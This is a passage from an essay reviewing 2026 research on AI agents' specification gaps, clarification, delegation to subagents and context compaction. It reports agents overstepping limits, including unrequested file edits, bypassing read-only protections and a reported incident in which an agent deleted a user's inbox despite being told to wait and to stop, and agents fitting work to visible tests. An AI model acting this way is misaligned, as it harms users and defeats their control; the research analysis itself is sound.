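*On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) gives two possible explanations for why machines fail to communicate intelligently with people. Machines may lack computing power, which will come with time, or the idea that humans and machines are reducible to one another may be flawed. Language models have made the first explanation seem much more plausible for the copier's particular failures. An agent that received the question about the four copies as text could compare it with the length of the document and explain the mistake. It could also record that the master copy already existed, and it doesn't have to match its user to one of a fixed set of plans.

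Suchman's argument about endless explanation still holds, because it concerns descriptions and not the machine that processes them, but it matters less when a model can fill many of the gaps as a person would. Her point about access has weakened less. An agent can read only what someone has recorded and given it permission to open, and in September it had no access to the customer's claim, just as the copier had none to the spoken question. The problem with the bound document could also recur, since a standing instruction may still be true of the whole job after the work has moved past the step it was meant for.

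An agent with access to a situation may also fail to keep up with it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that includes a test of situational understanding in ChatGPT, concludes that language models produce fluent text but fail to track changes in a situation. Part of this failure may reflect older models, and an agent that can reread a file before acting can check for changes in a way that a plain chatbot can't.

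*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the asymmetry between people and language models is structural and holds however capable the model is. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, it argues that a model's words acquire meaning and practical significance through what the human recipient makes of them. This argument concerns what it takes to participate in communication and does not show that an agent will misjudge any given task. An agent could lack a person's standing in a conversation and still notice that a document has more than one page. More practically, the paper warns that better models produce more persuasive output, which makes the asymmetry easier to forget. The copier's user took a terse status message as a yes, and a fluent, reassuring paragraph would have been even easier to accept.

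Even an agent with access to all the facts would have to judge which ones mattered. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal assistant that receives three signals at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning comes first, but the messages would have come first if they had been about an injured child on the way to hospital. Dias Ferreira argues that nothing in the signals themselves determines this order. The paper is theoretical and does not test a system. A good model could probably rank these three signals from general knowledge. It would have more trouble ranking two ordinary work deadlines, because the right order depends on what the user has promised and to whom.

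## The gap between what the user asks and what the task requires

If an agent can't tell which of two deadlines matters more, it can ask its user, who will usually know. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes thirty actions to build a report table by calendar quarter when the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have saved the work, because the user knew the answer but hadn't mentioned it. Other missing information is harder to get. Suppose the company's earlier reports also leave out refunds. The user may have forgotten this, but the agent could notice it by opening last quarter's file. Suppose also that the regional managers turn out to read the report on their phones, where the table is too wide. Nobody could have told the agent this before someone tried to use the table.

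All of these requirements are part of the specification gap, the difference between the requirements a user states and those the task imposes. But an agent has to deal with them differently. It can ask about the fiscal year and look up how to treat refunds, while the problem with the phones can only become apparent once somebody uses the report.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such gaps are, using 100 sessions drawn at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, with about 17 user messages per session. Annotators judged that 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements users added later from information it already had. That information included errors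 and results that appeared during the session, so the agent could not necessarily have inferred as many at the start. The annotators also knew how each session ended, which probably made some requirements look more foreseeable than they were. Even so, the agents seem to have had a good deal of usable evidence that they didn't use.

### The payment that had already gone through

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", but the shop's request logs show that a payment that times out has usually succeeded and only the response has been lost. A module that simply pays again will charge many customers twice.

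The stated requirement is that the shop retries the payment after a timeout. The true requirements also include charging each order exactly once. The agent works from its inferred requirements, a list that starts with the instruction and can grow as the agent reads. If the agent reads the logs, it can add the single-charge requirement to its list and write a module that checks for an existing charge before retrying.

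In the paper's notation, the true requirements form a set R = {r₁, …, rₙ}. Each requirement is a test that gives 1 if the finished project, in state x, meets it and 0 if not. The outcome is the product of the tests:

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

A single failed requirement therefore makes the whole outcome 0, however well the rest of the work is done.

| What the agent builds | Order completed after a timeout | Order charged exactly once | Outcome U |
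|---|---|---|---|
| A module that pays again, as instructed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A module that looks for an existing charge first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The user's understanding (R̃) of the requirements (R) may be incomplete or wrong. The specification gap is the difference between R and R̃₀, the user's understanding at the start. It can close either when the user notices a problem, such as a customer being charged twice, and sends a new instruction, or when the agent brings its own list of requirements, R̂, closer to R before it delivers anything. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it achieves U = 1 while the user's stated requirements are still incomplete.

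The paper separates the goal of a step from what the surrounding work needs, much as activity theory does, though it does not use that theory. By the definition used so far, the double charge is not a detached operation, because the agent could have checked the logs. It would become one if the only record of the charge were at a bank whose systems the agent could not reach. The formula also assumes that somebody could specify R before the work begins. That is reasonable for charging customers once, but less so for a report whose readers have yet to discover what they want from it. If Leontiev is right about how people arrive at goals, many tasks are partly like the report.

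### How well agents find what the user left out

To measure this ability, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of the requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in half of the tasks, and two in the rest. An agent can discover every missing requirement from the project's code, its records or an experiment.

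A language model plays the project's owner, who does not know the missing requirements. If the agent asks about one, the owner says it doesn't know and tells the agent to find out from the project. When a delivery fails, the owner sees one practical consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and writes a new message about it. The agent can deliver up to four times.

The study compared three configurations. The "literal" prompt told the agent to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification and to infer nothing further from the project's records. The "partial" configuration used the same incomplete instruction, but its prompt described the owner's messages as evidence that might be incomplete or mistaken, and told the agent to investigate. The "full" configuration kept the "partial" prompt but used an instruction that stated all five requirements. The table gives the percentage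 of tasks in which five of the models met every requirement.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, by the fourth delivery | Full, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |

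For the eight strongest of the twelve models tested, the success rate on the first delivery was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. All-or-nothing scoring makes the drop look especially steep. Kimi K3 met 69% of individual requirements with the partial instruction and 92% with the full one.

On that more lenient measure, the partial configuration beat the literal one by 16 to 34 points at the first delivery. Liu and colleagues present this as the gain from prompting a model to treat instructions as evidence. But the literal agents were told not to infer anything, so the comparison probably overstates how much the same prompt would help an agent with ordinary instructions.

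A planning phase did not help. Three models first investigated the project without being able to edit it, then wrote a plan and followed it. Success stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These drops are two or three tasks out of 64, so they may be noise. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

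### Evidence the agents had and did not use

Liu and colleagues read through 100 failed runs from the partial configuration and gave each one a main cause. In 72 of them, the agent had mishandled evidence about what the task required:

- In 25 runs, it made up a rule of its own in place of the one the project defined, and kept defending it.
- In 21, it replayed a recorded case, the output showed the violation, and it never fixed the problem.
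- In 11, it repaired the instance the owner had reported and left the underlying rule unmet.
- In 10, it followed a mistaken belief of the owner's although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter.

In another four runs the agent broke something that had worked, and 24 runs collapsed, for example into endless repetition of the same call. The small open models usually collapsed in this way.

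The owner's feedback was of limited help because it described a symptom, and the agent still had to work out the rule. In one task, the owner reported that a connection had stayed open after a response ended. The program was required to close every response exactly once, whether it finished, failed or was abandoned halfway. An agent could fix and test only the reported case, and its test would pass without the full requirement being met. Across the eight strongest models, 40% of the requirements behind such reports were still unmet two deliveries later. The same models met 84% of those when the instruction stated the rule, so writing the code was evidently not the main difficulty.

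The models also differed in when they learned the requirements. In one task, the user asks for a nightly check of a company's server settings but states only one of the five requirements. Kimi K3's first delivery met three, two of which it had found in the records. GPT-5.6 Luna at first met only the stated one, but after three complaints it met all five, including one that no message had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Sol met two at the start and never met any more, and it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

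These effects may be larger or smaller in real projects. AI agents built the tasks from fully specified ones, and human experts then reviewed and repaired them. While building them, the agents removed every sentence that stated a rule outright and left only records from which the rule could be inferred. Real projects often have comments and manuals that state such rules plainly, so TiGanEval may be harder than ordinary work in that respect. It may be easier in another, because its designers made sure the answer was always somewhere in a fairly small workspace. The simulated owner was consistent. When Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed what the owner had observed and nothing more. But they acknowledge that real users sometimes behave differently, expressing only part of what they believe or bringing up requirements bit by bit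 without a failure to prompt them.

Results are similar for requests that people wrote for real projects. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 open-source projects and kept their original wording. One report describes a bug in which importing a tab-separated file strips spaces it should keep. It does not mention that importing comma-separated files, which uses the same code, must keep working as before. Tasks had between four and five such unstated requirements on average. The agents could not ask anyone for clarification, and they resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A missed or misunderstood requirement was the most common cause of failure in most combinations of agent and model, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. The method somewhat favours that result, because a language model judge assigned each failure to the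 earliest stage at which the run went wrong, and understanding the requirements is the first stage. The reference answers also drew on the change the developers eventually merged, so a few of the requirements may just be one developer's choice among several reasonable ones.

### How often agents ask, and how much it helps

Agents could ask the user about much of what a request leaves out, but most seldom do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints. It ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software around the model. In three harnesses, agents asked for clarification in roughly 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete information. In the fourth they asked in 27%, so the harness seems to matter a good deal here, more than the choice of model did.

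Missing constraints produced the most worrying results. Agents whose instructions left out the relevant restrictions completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as agents with full information, but every completed run broke one of the unstated rules. Some of these runs look very much like detached operations, although an agent might have guessed some of the rules, such as not opening a file of credentials. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received full information, success would have risen by 24 points where the goal was missing but by only 3 where the constraints were, because agents rarely asked about constraints. A missing prohibition is harder to notice because, unlike a missing goal, it doesn't stop the work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that write research reports, accordingly separates agents that ask or state an assumption from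 those that answer as if nothing were missing.

When agents do ask, the answers help a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, who knew all the requirements, for as long as it liked. It then built the software without further contact. Two models also did the tasks under other conditions:

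| Tasks passed (%) | No questions | Questions before coding | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Among the nine models that asked questions before coding, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best with 67%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60%. Their questioning held many of the models back. The client answered only what the agent asked, and each agent decided when to stop asking. By then, the agents had fully uncovered between 34% and 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. All of them had been told to clarify the important details, so an agent without that instruction would probably find out less.

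A missing detail can have an even larger effect on small, self-contained problems. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed or blurred information in short programming exercises. GPT-4o, by now an old model, solved 89% of the clarified versions and 9% of the ambiguous ones. Such a drop is unsurprising when an exercise has lost the sentence that says what the program should do. The results for conversation are more informative. With a prompt that encouraged them to ask questions, eleven coding agents and models, most of them from 2025, each recovered between 39% and 95% of the missing premises.

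### What a question costs

Every question takes some of the user's time, and agents differ in how much they use. In *ClarEval*, agents averaged between 1.5 and 2.4 turns of conversation for each premise they managed to clarify. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the type of data and waited for the reply before asking about the sort order. Most people would probably prefer one long message to three interruptions, even though it takes more effort to read.

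Asking becomes a greater burden when one person is responsible for several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited supply shared across tasks. Searching for an answer spares the person but takes up agent time that could go to other work, whereas an agent that has asked can do other work until the reply comes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, and that it account for the user's chance to correct the work afterwards. Under this rule, an agent should pick a chart's colour without asking, since the user can change it in seconds. It should be much more careful with a payment, which is troublesome to undo once a customer has been charged.

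Training can make agents ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions. It judged correctly whether a question was needed in about 84% of cases, across both vague and complete instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how accurately they judged when to ask, so a high rate of questions does not by itself show that an agent is a good collaborator.

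The timing of questions also matters. In SWE-Clar, the two models tested both ways did much worse when they mixed questions with coding than when they asked everything first: GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The simulated client had complete and unchanging knowledge from the first message, so there was nothing to discover along the way, and the result doesn't show that real projects should settle every requirement at the start. In the real Upwork conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, but nearly a third came up later, and a freelancer who had stopped listening would have missed them.

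### Whether stronger models will close the gap

There is reason to hope that the problem will disappear as models improve. If about half of the later requirements can already be inferred, a better model should infer more of them. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in SWE-Clar than GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 57% of the tasks, and it was also better at explaining what the client wanted. TiGanEval did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the large losses it reports may already be out of date for the best agents.

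However, models that are good at coding don't reliably have this ability. MiMo v2.6 Flash had the highest success rate in TiGanEval when the instruction was complete, at 82.8%, but its rate on the first delivery was 18.8% when the instruction was incomplete. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models under full information but came fourth and fifth when information was missing. These results compare models available at about the same time, so they can't show that progress will stall. But they suggest that developers who train and test only on complete instructions may not notice whether their models are improving on incomplete ones.

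Some failures would remain even if the user wrote everything down. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written requirement for a new AI agent and a couple of example cases, then tested the results on hidden cases. These covered clauses that were in the requirement but not in the examples. The best coding agents averaged 19.1 out of 100 at creating an agent from scratch and 31.6 at extending an existing one. Newly created agents that scored 90 or more on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The written requirements were sufficient, but the coding agents had largely fitted their work to the examples instead.

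Better models will probably find more of what is in the files, and may get better at deciding what to ask the user. They still won't be able to look up information that was never recorded, such as a promise the user made over lunch.

### Inferring without overstepping

An agent that looks beyond its instructions may also do things nobody wanted. TiGanEval barely tests for this. In the task about server settings, for instance, the agent could edit only one working file, so it had little opportunity to do damage elsewhere. On a real computer, it may have access to much more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, and that an agent can finish the stated task while also taking actions its user never approved.

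Such additions are common, at least in mild forms. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases on coding tasks, and unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, though a stray test file is usually just clutter. Lim and Neo (2026) examined more serious cases in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off 100 real SWE-chat sessions partway and had a simulated user continue each one with one of three models. When the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, the models still edited files in 6 to 31 sessions out of 100. In one case, the user asked why a program was built to fail silently, and Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and changed three files. Some of the other edits touched only comments or documentation, which a human checker was inclined to excuse. Across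 all scenarios, about seven sessions in ten got the lowest score for overreach.

The models that infer the most may also overstep the most. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the sessions that contained only questions, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6. In TiGanEval, Kimi K3 met every requirement on its first delivery in 21.9% of the tasks with a partial instruction, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 4.7%. Two models are far too few to establish a trade-off, but a readiness to act on hints could explain both differences.

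Stating a task's limits makes agents much less likely to exceed them. Lim and Neo also gave the agents a feature to build that required changing a file marked read-only. The models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100, perhaps because they treated it as a fault. When the project's instructions prohibited changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed it, and Kimi K3 did so in 13 sessions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a similar effect from a study with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Removing an explicit statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. According to the survey, this suggests that the agent was matching a sentence in the prompt rather than inferring the task's limits for itself. Even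 if that is so, a user who can foresee a limit gains a lot by stating it in one sentence.

Part of the dispute goes away if we distinguish inferring what the requested work must do from inferring permission to do something else. The agent can see from the shop's logs that its retry module must check for an existing charge. That check is part of doing the requested job properly, and few users would object to it. The same logs might show that last month's customers had already paid twice. Refunding them could well be right for the business, but the user asked for a retry module, and the refunds would move real money based on the agent's own reading of the records. The agent should report what it found and leave the decision about refunds to the user.

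## What is lost when one agent delegates to another

A subagent that finds last month's double payments in the shop's logs can report them only to the orchestrator, whereas an agent working directly for the user could report them to the user. The orchestrator may have asked only for a check that the new module works. Delegation therefore adds a second handover to the one between user and agent, and information can be lost there in either direction.

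### How a task reaches a subagent and comes back

Suppose in September the web-hosting company's engineer asks an agent to free disk space on all twenty servers. Unlike the earlier agent, this one can read the company's email and knows about the customer's claim. It acts as orchestrator and writes a prompt for a separate subagent to handle each server, such as "delete log files more than ninety days old". Each subagent starts with a fresh context window that contains only the prompt and some standing instructions, not the email. It deletes the files, checks the disk and reports how much space it freed. The orchestrator never sees the commands the subagent ran or the names of the files it deleted. It adds up the twenty amounts and reports the total to the engineer.

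The orchestrator left the claim out of its instructions to the subagent, perhaps because the claim did not seem relevant to deleting files. It could also have added an assumption, such as that every server keeps its logs in the same folder. When a subagent reports back, it may leave out its doubts, its failed attempts and anything odd it noticed, such as a folder labelled "May outage".

Some of this loss is intentional. A subagent may read fifty web pages to find one date, and the orchestrator usually does better if it receives only the date, because models tend to do worse as their context windows fill up. The handover is therefore meant to discard most of what each agent knows, and the hard part is choosing what to keep. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 advice that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.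 An objective could include the reason for the work, but the list doesn't mention it.

### Looking up facts with and without subagents

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested delegation on questions that ought to suit it. Each question required several independent facts: the release years of five books, the ages of the winners of a particular Nobel Prize, the growth rates of four economies, or the launch years of four products. An orchestrator could send each item to a different subagent.

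The study used four 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. The orchestrator and subagents always ran the same model. Some of the facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoff (the end of their training data) and others from after it. The table gives the average share of items that each setup got right.

| Setup | How it works | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
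|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | One model answers from memory | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | One model searches the web itself | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | The orchestrator answers from memory or sends the item to a subagent that can search | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | The orchestrator has to send every item to a subagent that can search | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Four models, four sets of questions and two periods make 32 comparisons. Optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 of them, better in 7 and equally well in 3. Forced delegation did worse in 21, better in 10 and equally well in 1. The delegating setups even had more resources, because the orchestrator could call subagents as often as the single agent could search, and each subagent could make two searches.

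Many of the individual differences are too small to mean much, such as those on the recent Nobel questions, which cover only 24 people. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, while on recent growth rates GPT-5 fell from 0.89 to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced. But the average drop after the cutoff needs an explanation, since the single agent had the same search tool and hardly lost any accuracy on recent facts.

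### Wrong guesses on the way down

Part of the explanation is that an orchestrator has to write a request about something it may never have heard of. The questions about books, as Stojanovska and colleagues quote them, listed the titles without identifying them as books. Orchestrators often added this detail. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 specified the type of work for up to 98% of the older titles, and 93% of these additions were right. For books from 2026, only 4% to 6% of its additions were right.

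One of those books was *The Night We Met*, a novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name, and the subagent correctly replied 2015. The study does not use activity theory, but in the terms used so far, this lookup is a clear example of a detached operation. The subagent had no way to catch GPT-5's mistake, because nothing in its context window indicated that the user had a book in mind.

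The case of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, is less clear. GPT-5 told the subagent to find "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The novel appeared three times in the search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed this on as its final answer. The subagent had evidence that something was wrong with the request, but it may have ignored that evidence because it was not looking for a book.

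A single agent can make the same wrong guess when it types a search query. But it reads the results itself and can look back and see that it added the word "film". A subagent can't tell which words in its prompt came from the user and which the orchestrator added. It also misses what the other subagents learn. If the first title on a list turns out to be a new novel, the next one probably is too, but only an agent that sees both can use that clue.

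So giving a subagent more context can do harm if that context is wrong. Prohibiting additions would still be a mistake, because many of them help. When an orchestrator added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, to a request about *Sebring*, the subagent found the right book. An orchestrator could perhaps forward the user's own words and label its guesses as guesses, so that the subagent could drop any that the evidence contradicts. Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

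### Missing evidence on the way back

Websites often block automated visitors. When this happened, a single agent still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The items may have differed in difficulty, but another plausible reason for the gap is that a single agent sees the error and can try another source, whereas an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. In one run, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

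The orchestrator also receives an answer without the evidence for it, which makes the answer hard to judge. For recent facts, orchestrators sent another query about 8.8% of the items they already had correct answers for. They also rejected correct answers, though rarely (at most 0.3% of them). In one case, a subagent running gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected this because the date in its own memory was 2022.

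Stojanovska and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches made little difference. They also told subagents to report every page they could not open. On recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's score to 0.51 when delegation was optional and 0.44 when it was forced, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation and from 0.73 to 0.64 with forced delegation. Sending the subagent's whole record back to the orchestrator would preserve the evidence but fill the context window that delegation was meant to keep short.

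### Delegation by newer models

Two benchmarks from 2026 test more recent models on longer tasks, and their results are more favourable to delegation. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 166 office and research tasks, such as surveying papers and preparing a presentation on them. Annotators judged that subagents would help with 89 of the tasks, because parts of the work could run in parallel or involved a lot of reading, and that one agent could handle the other 77 efficiently enough.

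Models differed in when they delegated. GPT-5.6 Sol called subagents in 93.5% of the tasks that did not need them, while MiniMax-M3 called none in about 80% of the tasks that did. Having subagents available improved some models' results and worsened GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kimi K3 solved 10.2 percentage points more of the tasks than it did as a single agent and cost $0.40 less per task. Qwen 3.8 Max had the same gain in success but cost a dollar more per task. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task and solved fewer. On the tasks it chose to delegate, its success rate was about three-quarters of what it achieved alone.

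Better decisions about when to delegate may not be enough. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash an ideal plan for each task, which specified when to call subagents, which kinds to call and what each should do. The model followed these plans closely and needed somewhat fewer steps than a single agent, but it was no more successful, and its successful runs cost roughly three times as much. One possible reason is that information still got lost in the handovers. Another is that a single agent could already manage most of these tasks, so there was little to gain.

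The paper's case analysis gives some support to the idea that handovers caused trouble. In cases where a single agent succeeded and the setup with subagents failed, more than half of the failures came from what Ding and colleagues call "delegated failure propagation", in which a subagent's failure carries through to the final result. In 305 of the 625 cases where the setup with subagents did better, the orchestrator had done the whole task itself, so not all of the benefits came from delegation.

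*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 400 tasks in which the orchestrator has to delegate, because it has no tools and cannot see part of the material. A language model separately scored how well each orchestrator split up the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining the results received the lowest scores overall, which suggests that, at least for these models, it is harder than handing out the work. Orchestrators had particular trouble when they had to fill in a table from many web searches or write a survey from the drafts of several subagents.

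SwarmBench also shows where subagents can be worth using. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that Gao and colleagues tested both as an orchestrator and alone. On questions about sets of more than two dozen documents, it scored 40.4 as an orchestrator and 16.1 alone, but on downloading batches of files, it scored 34.3 as an orchestrator and 40.1 alone. As an orchestrator it could assign work to other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of delegating. Still, it makes sense that subagents would help most when the material doesn't fit in one context window.

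### Handovers with a fixed structure

A free-form prompt can leave out a lot, so one remedy is to prescribe what a handover must contain. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) does this in a small way, as part of a system that mainly manages a model's memory, including by compaction. A subagent delegating to another subagent must fill in two fields: `delegated_scope`, which describes the work it is handing over, and `kept_work`, which describes the work it will still do itself. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly.

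This rule prevents a chain in which every agent passes the entire job to the next. It does little to prevent the losses described so far, since neither field covers the purpose of the work. It also exempts the first orchestrator, so it would not apply to the prompts about the twenty servers.

When LCM processes a large batch of items, it checks results differently. The orchestrator specifies the structure each answer should have, and the software sends back any answer that does not match. For a list of books, this check would catch a missing year but not a wrong one, such as 1913.

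No direct evidence shows that the two fields help. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but they do not report a comparison without the fields. Their coding agent averaged 74.8 on a benchmark of long texts, while Claude Code averaged 70.3 with the same main model. They attribute this lead to how LCM processes batches outside the model's context window.

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) structures the whole plan as a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. A model draws up the graph, and an ordinary scheduling program runs the subtasks in order. This keeps a subtask from starting before the results it needs exist, and it makes failures easier to locate. The model still decides what to write in each subtask, and could leave out the customer's claim there as easily as in a prompt.

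### Why a lemma is easy to hand over

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals. Delegation has been very successful in mathematical proof, where the work is about as well defined as it can be.

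In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and they also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the platform that solved this problem. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph in which each theorem links to the smaller statements its proof relies on, so an agent can see what still needs proving.

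A statement in this graph suits delegation because it gives every assumption the proof may use and exactly what the proof must establish. The rest of the project relies only on the statement, so any valid proof will do, and an agent can write one without knowing why the statement is needed.

Somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before others worked on it. This caught several false statements, but some got past a reviewer. One lemma was false because it assumed that two geometric objects had the same shape without requiring the match to respect the rule for adding their points. The agent that had approved it found its mistake only after another agent objected.

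A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will pass. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the final theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The platform had checked statements one at a time, so after the run the team rechecked all 29,511 theorems together, which included checking that each proof matched the statement it was supposed to prove.

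Even a correct statement omits information that the project needs. On the fourth day, an agent examined a lemma that another agent had estimated would take a few days. It realised that the proof required Ribet's level lowering, one of the deepest parts of the argument, which was expected to take months. The lemma covered a broad class of curves, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only one special kind, the Frey curve, for which the agent found a shortcut. An agent given only the lemma could have spent a long time proving a far more general result than the project needed.

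A later experiment used less specialised software. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens as the September team. But Anthropic had already decided the main divisions of the work. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), the definitions these used, and 47 lemmas with finished proofs.

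In addition to the lead's prompt, the helpers had a shared code repository and a database of tasks and notes, and they could ask the lead when a task was unclear. The subagents that Stojanovska and colleagues tested had only a prompt, and they ran on models about a year older. The requests they received, to find the release year of a film or a song, looked as complete as a lemma, but nobody had checked that the requests were about the right thing.

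## What is lost when an agent summarises its own history

An agent can lose context without delegating anything. When a long run fills the context window and the harness compacts the history into a summary, the agent knows only as much about its earlier work as the summary contains. It is then in much the same position as a subagent, except that no orchestrator has a fuller picture.

### How compaction works

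Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The harness keeps count of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used so far and compares the total with a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. When the run reaches the limit, the harness sends the model a prompt telling it to summarise the work.
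3. The harness discards the history and opens a fresh context window with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent works on until the window fills again. The next summary then covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since.

Products differ in the details. Some keep the last few turns word for word, and some clear out old tool results as well.

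Suppose the web-hosting company's engineer asks one agent to clean up all twenty servers and adds, "but ask me before you touch anything from May". After twelve servers, the agent's context window is full. It writes a summary saying that its task is to free disk space by deleting log files more than ninety days old, that twelve servers are done, and that server thirteen is next. The summary is clear enough for anyone to continue the work, but it leaves out the instruction about May, so the agent deletes the May logs on server thirteen. This would have been a plain mistake while the instruction was still in the context window, but it is now a detached operation because the agent has nowhere left to look the rule up.

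Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary favours what it needs to continue the task over the rules, which it needs only to continue correctly. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, add that people naturally describe progress in positive terms: what is finished, what remains and what to do next. A prohibition or a duty to wait for someone's approval is none of these, so a summary can seem complete without it. In terms of activity theory, which none of the studies in this section uses, the summary keeps the goal of the action but loses the rules that other parts of the activity impose on the action.

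### An inbox that outgrew its rule

In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other services. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* quotes Yue's request to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" but do nothing until told. The agent started deleting emails. Yue told it twice to stop, in different words, then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut it down.

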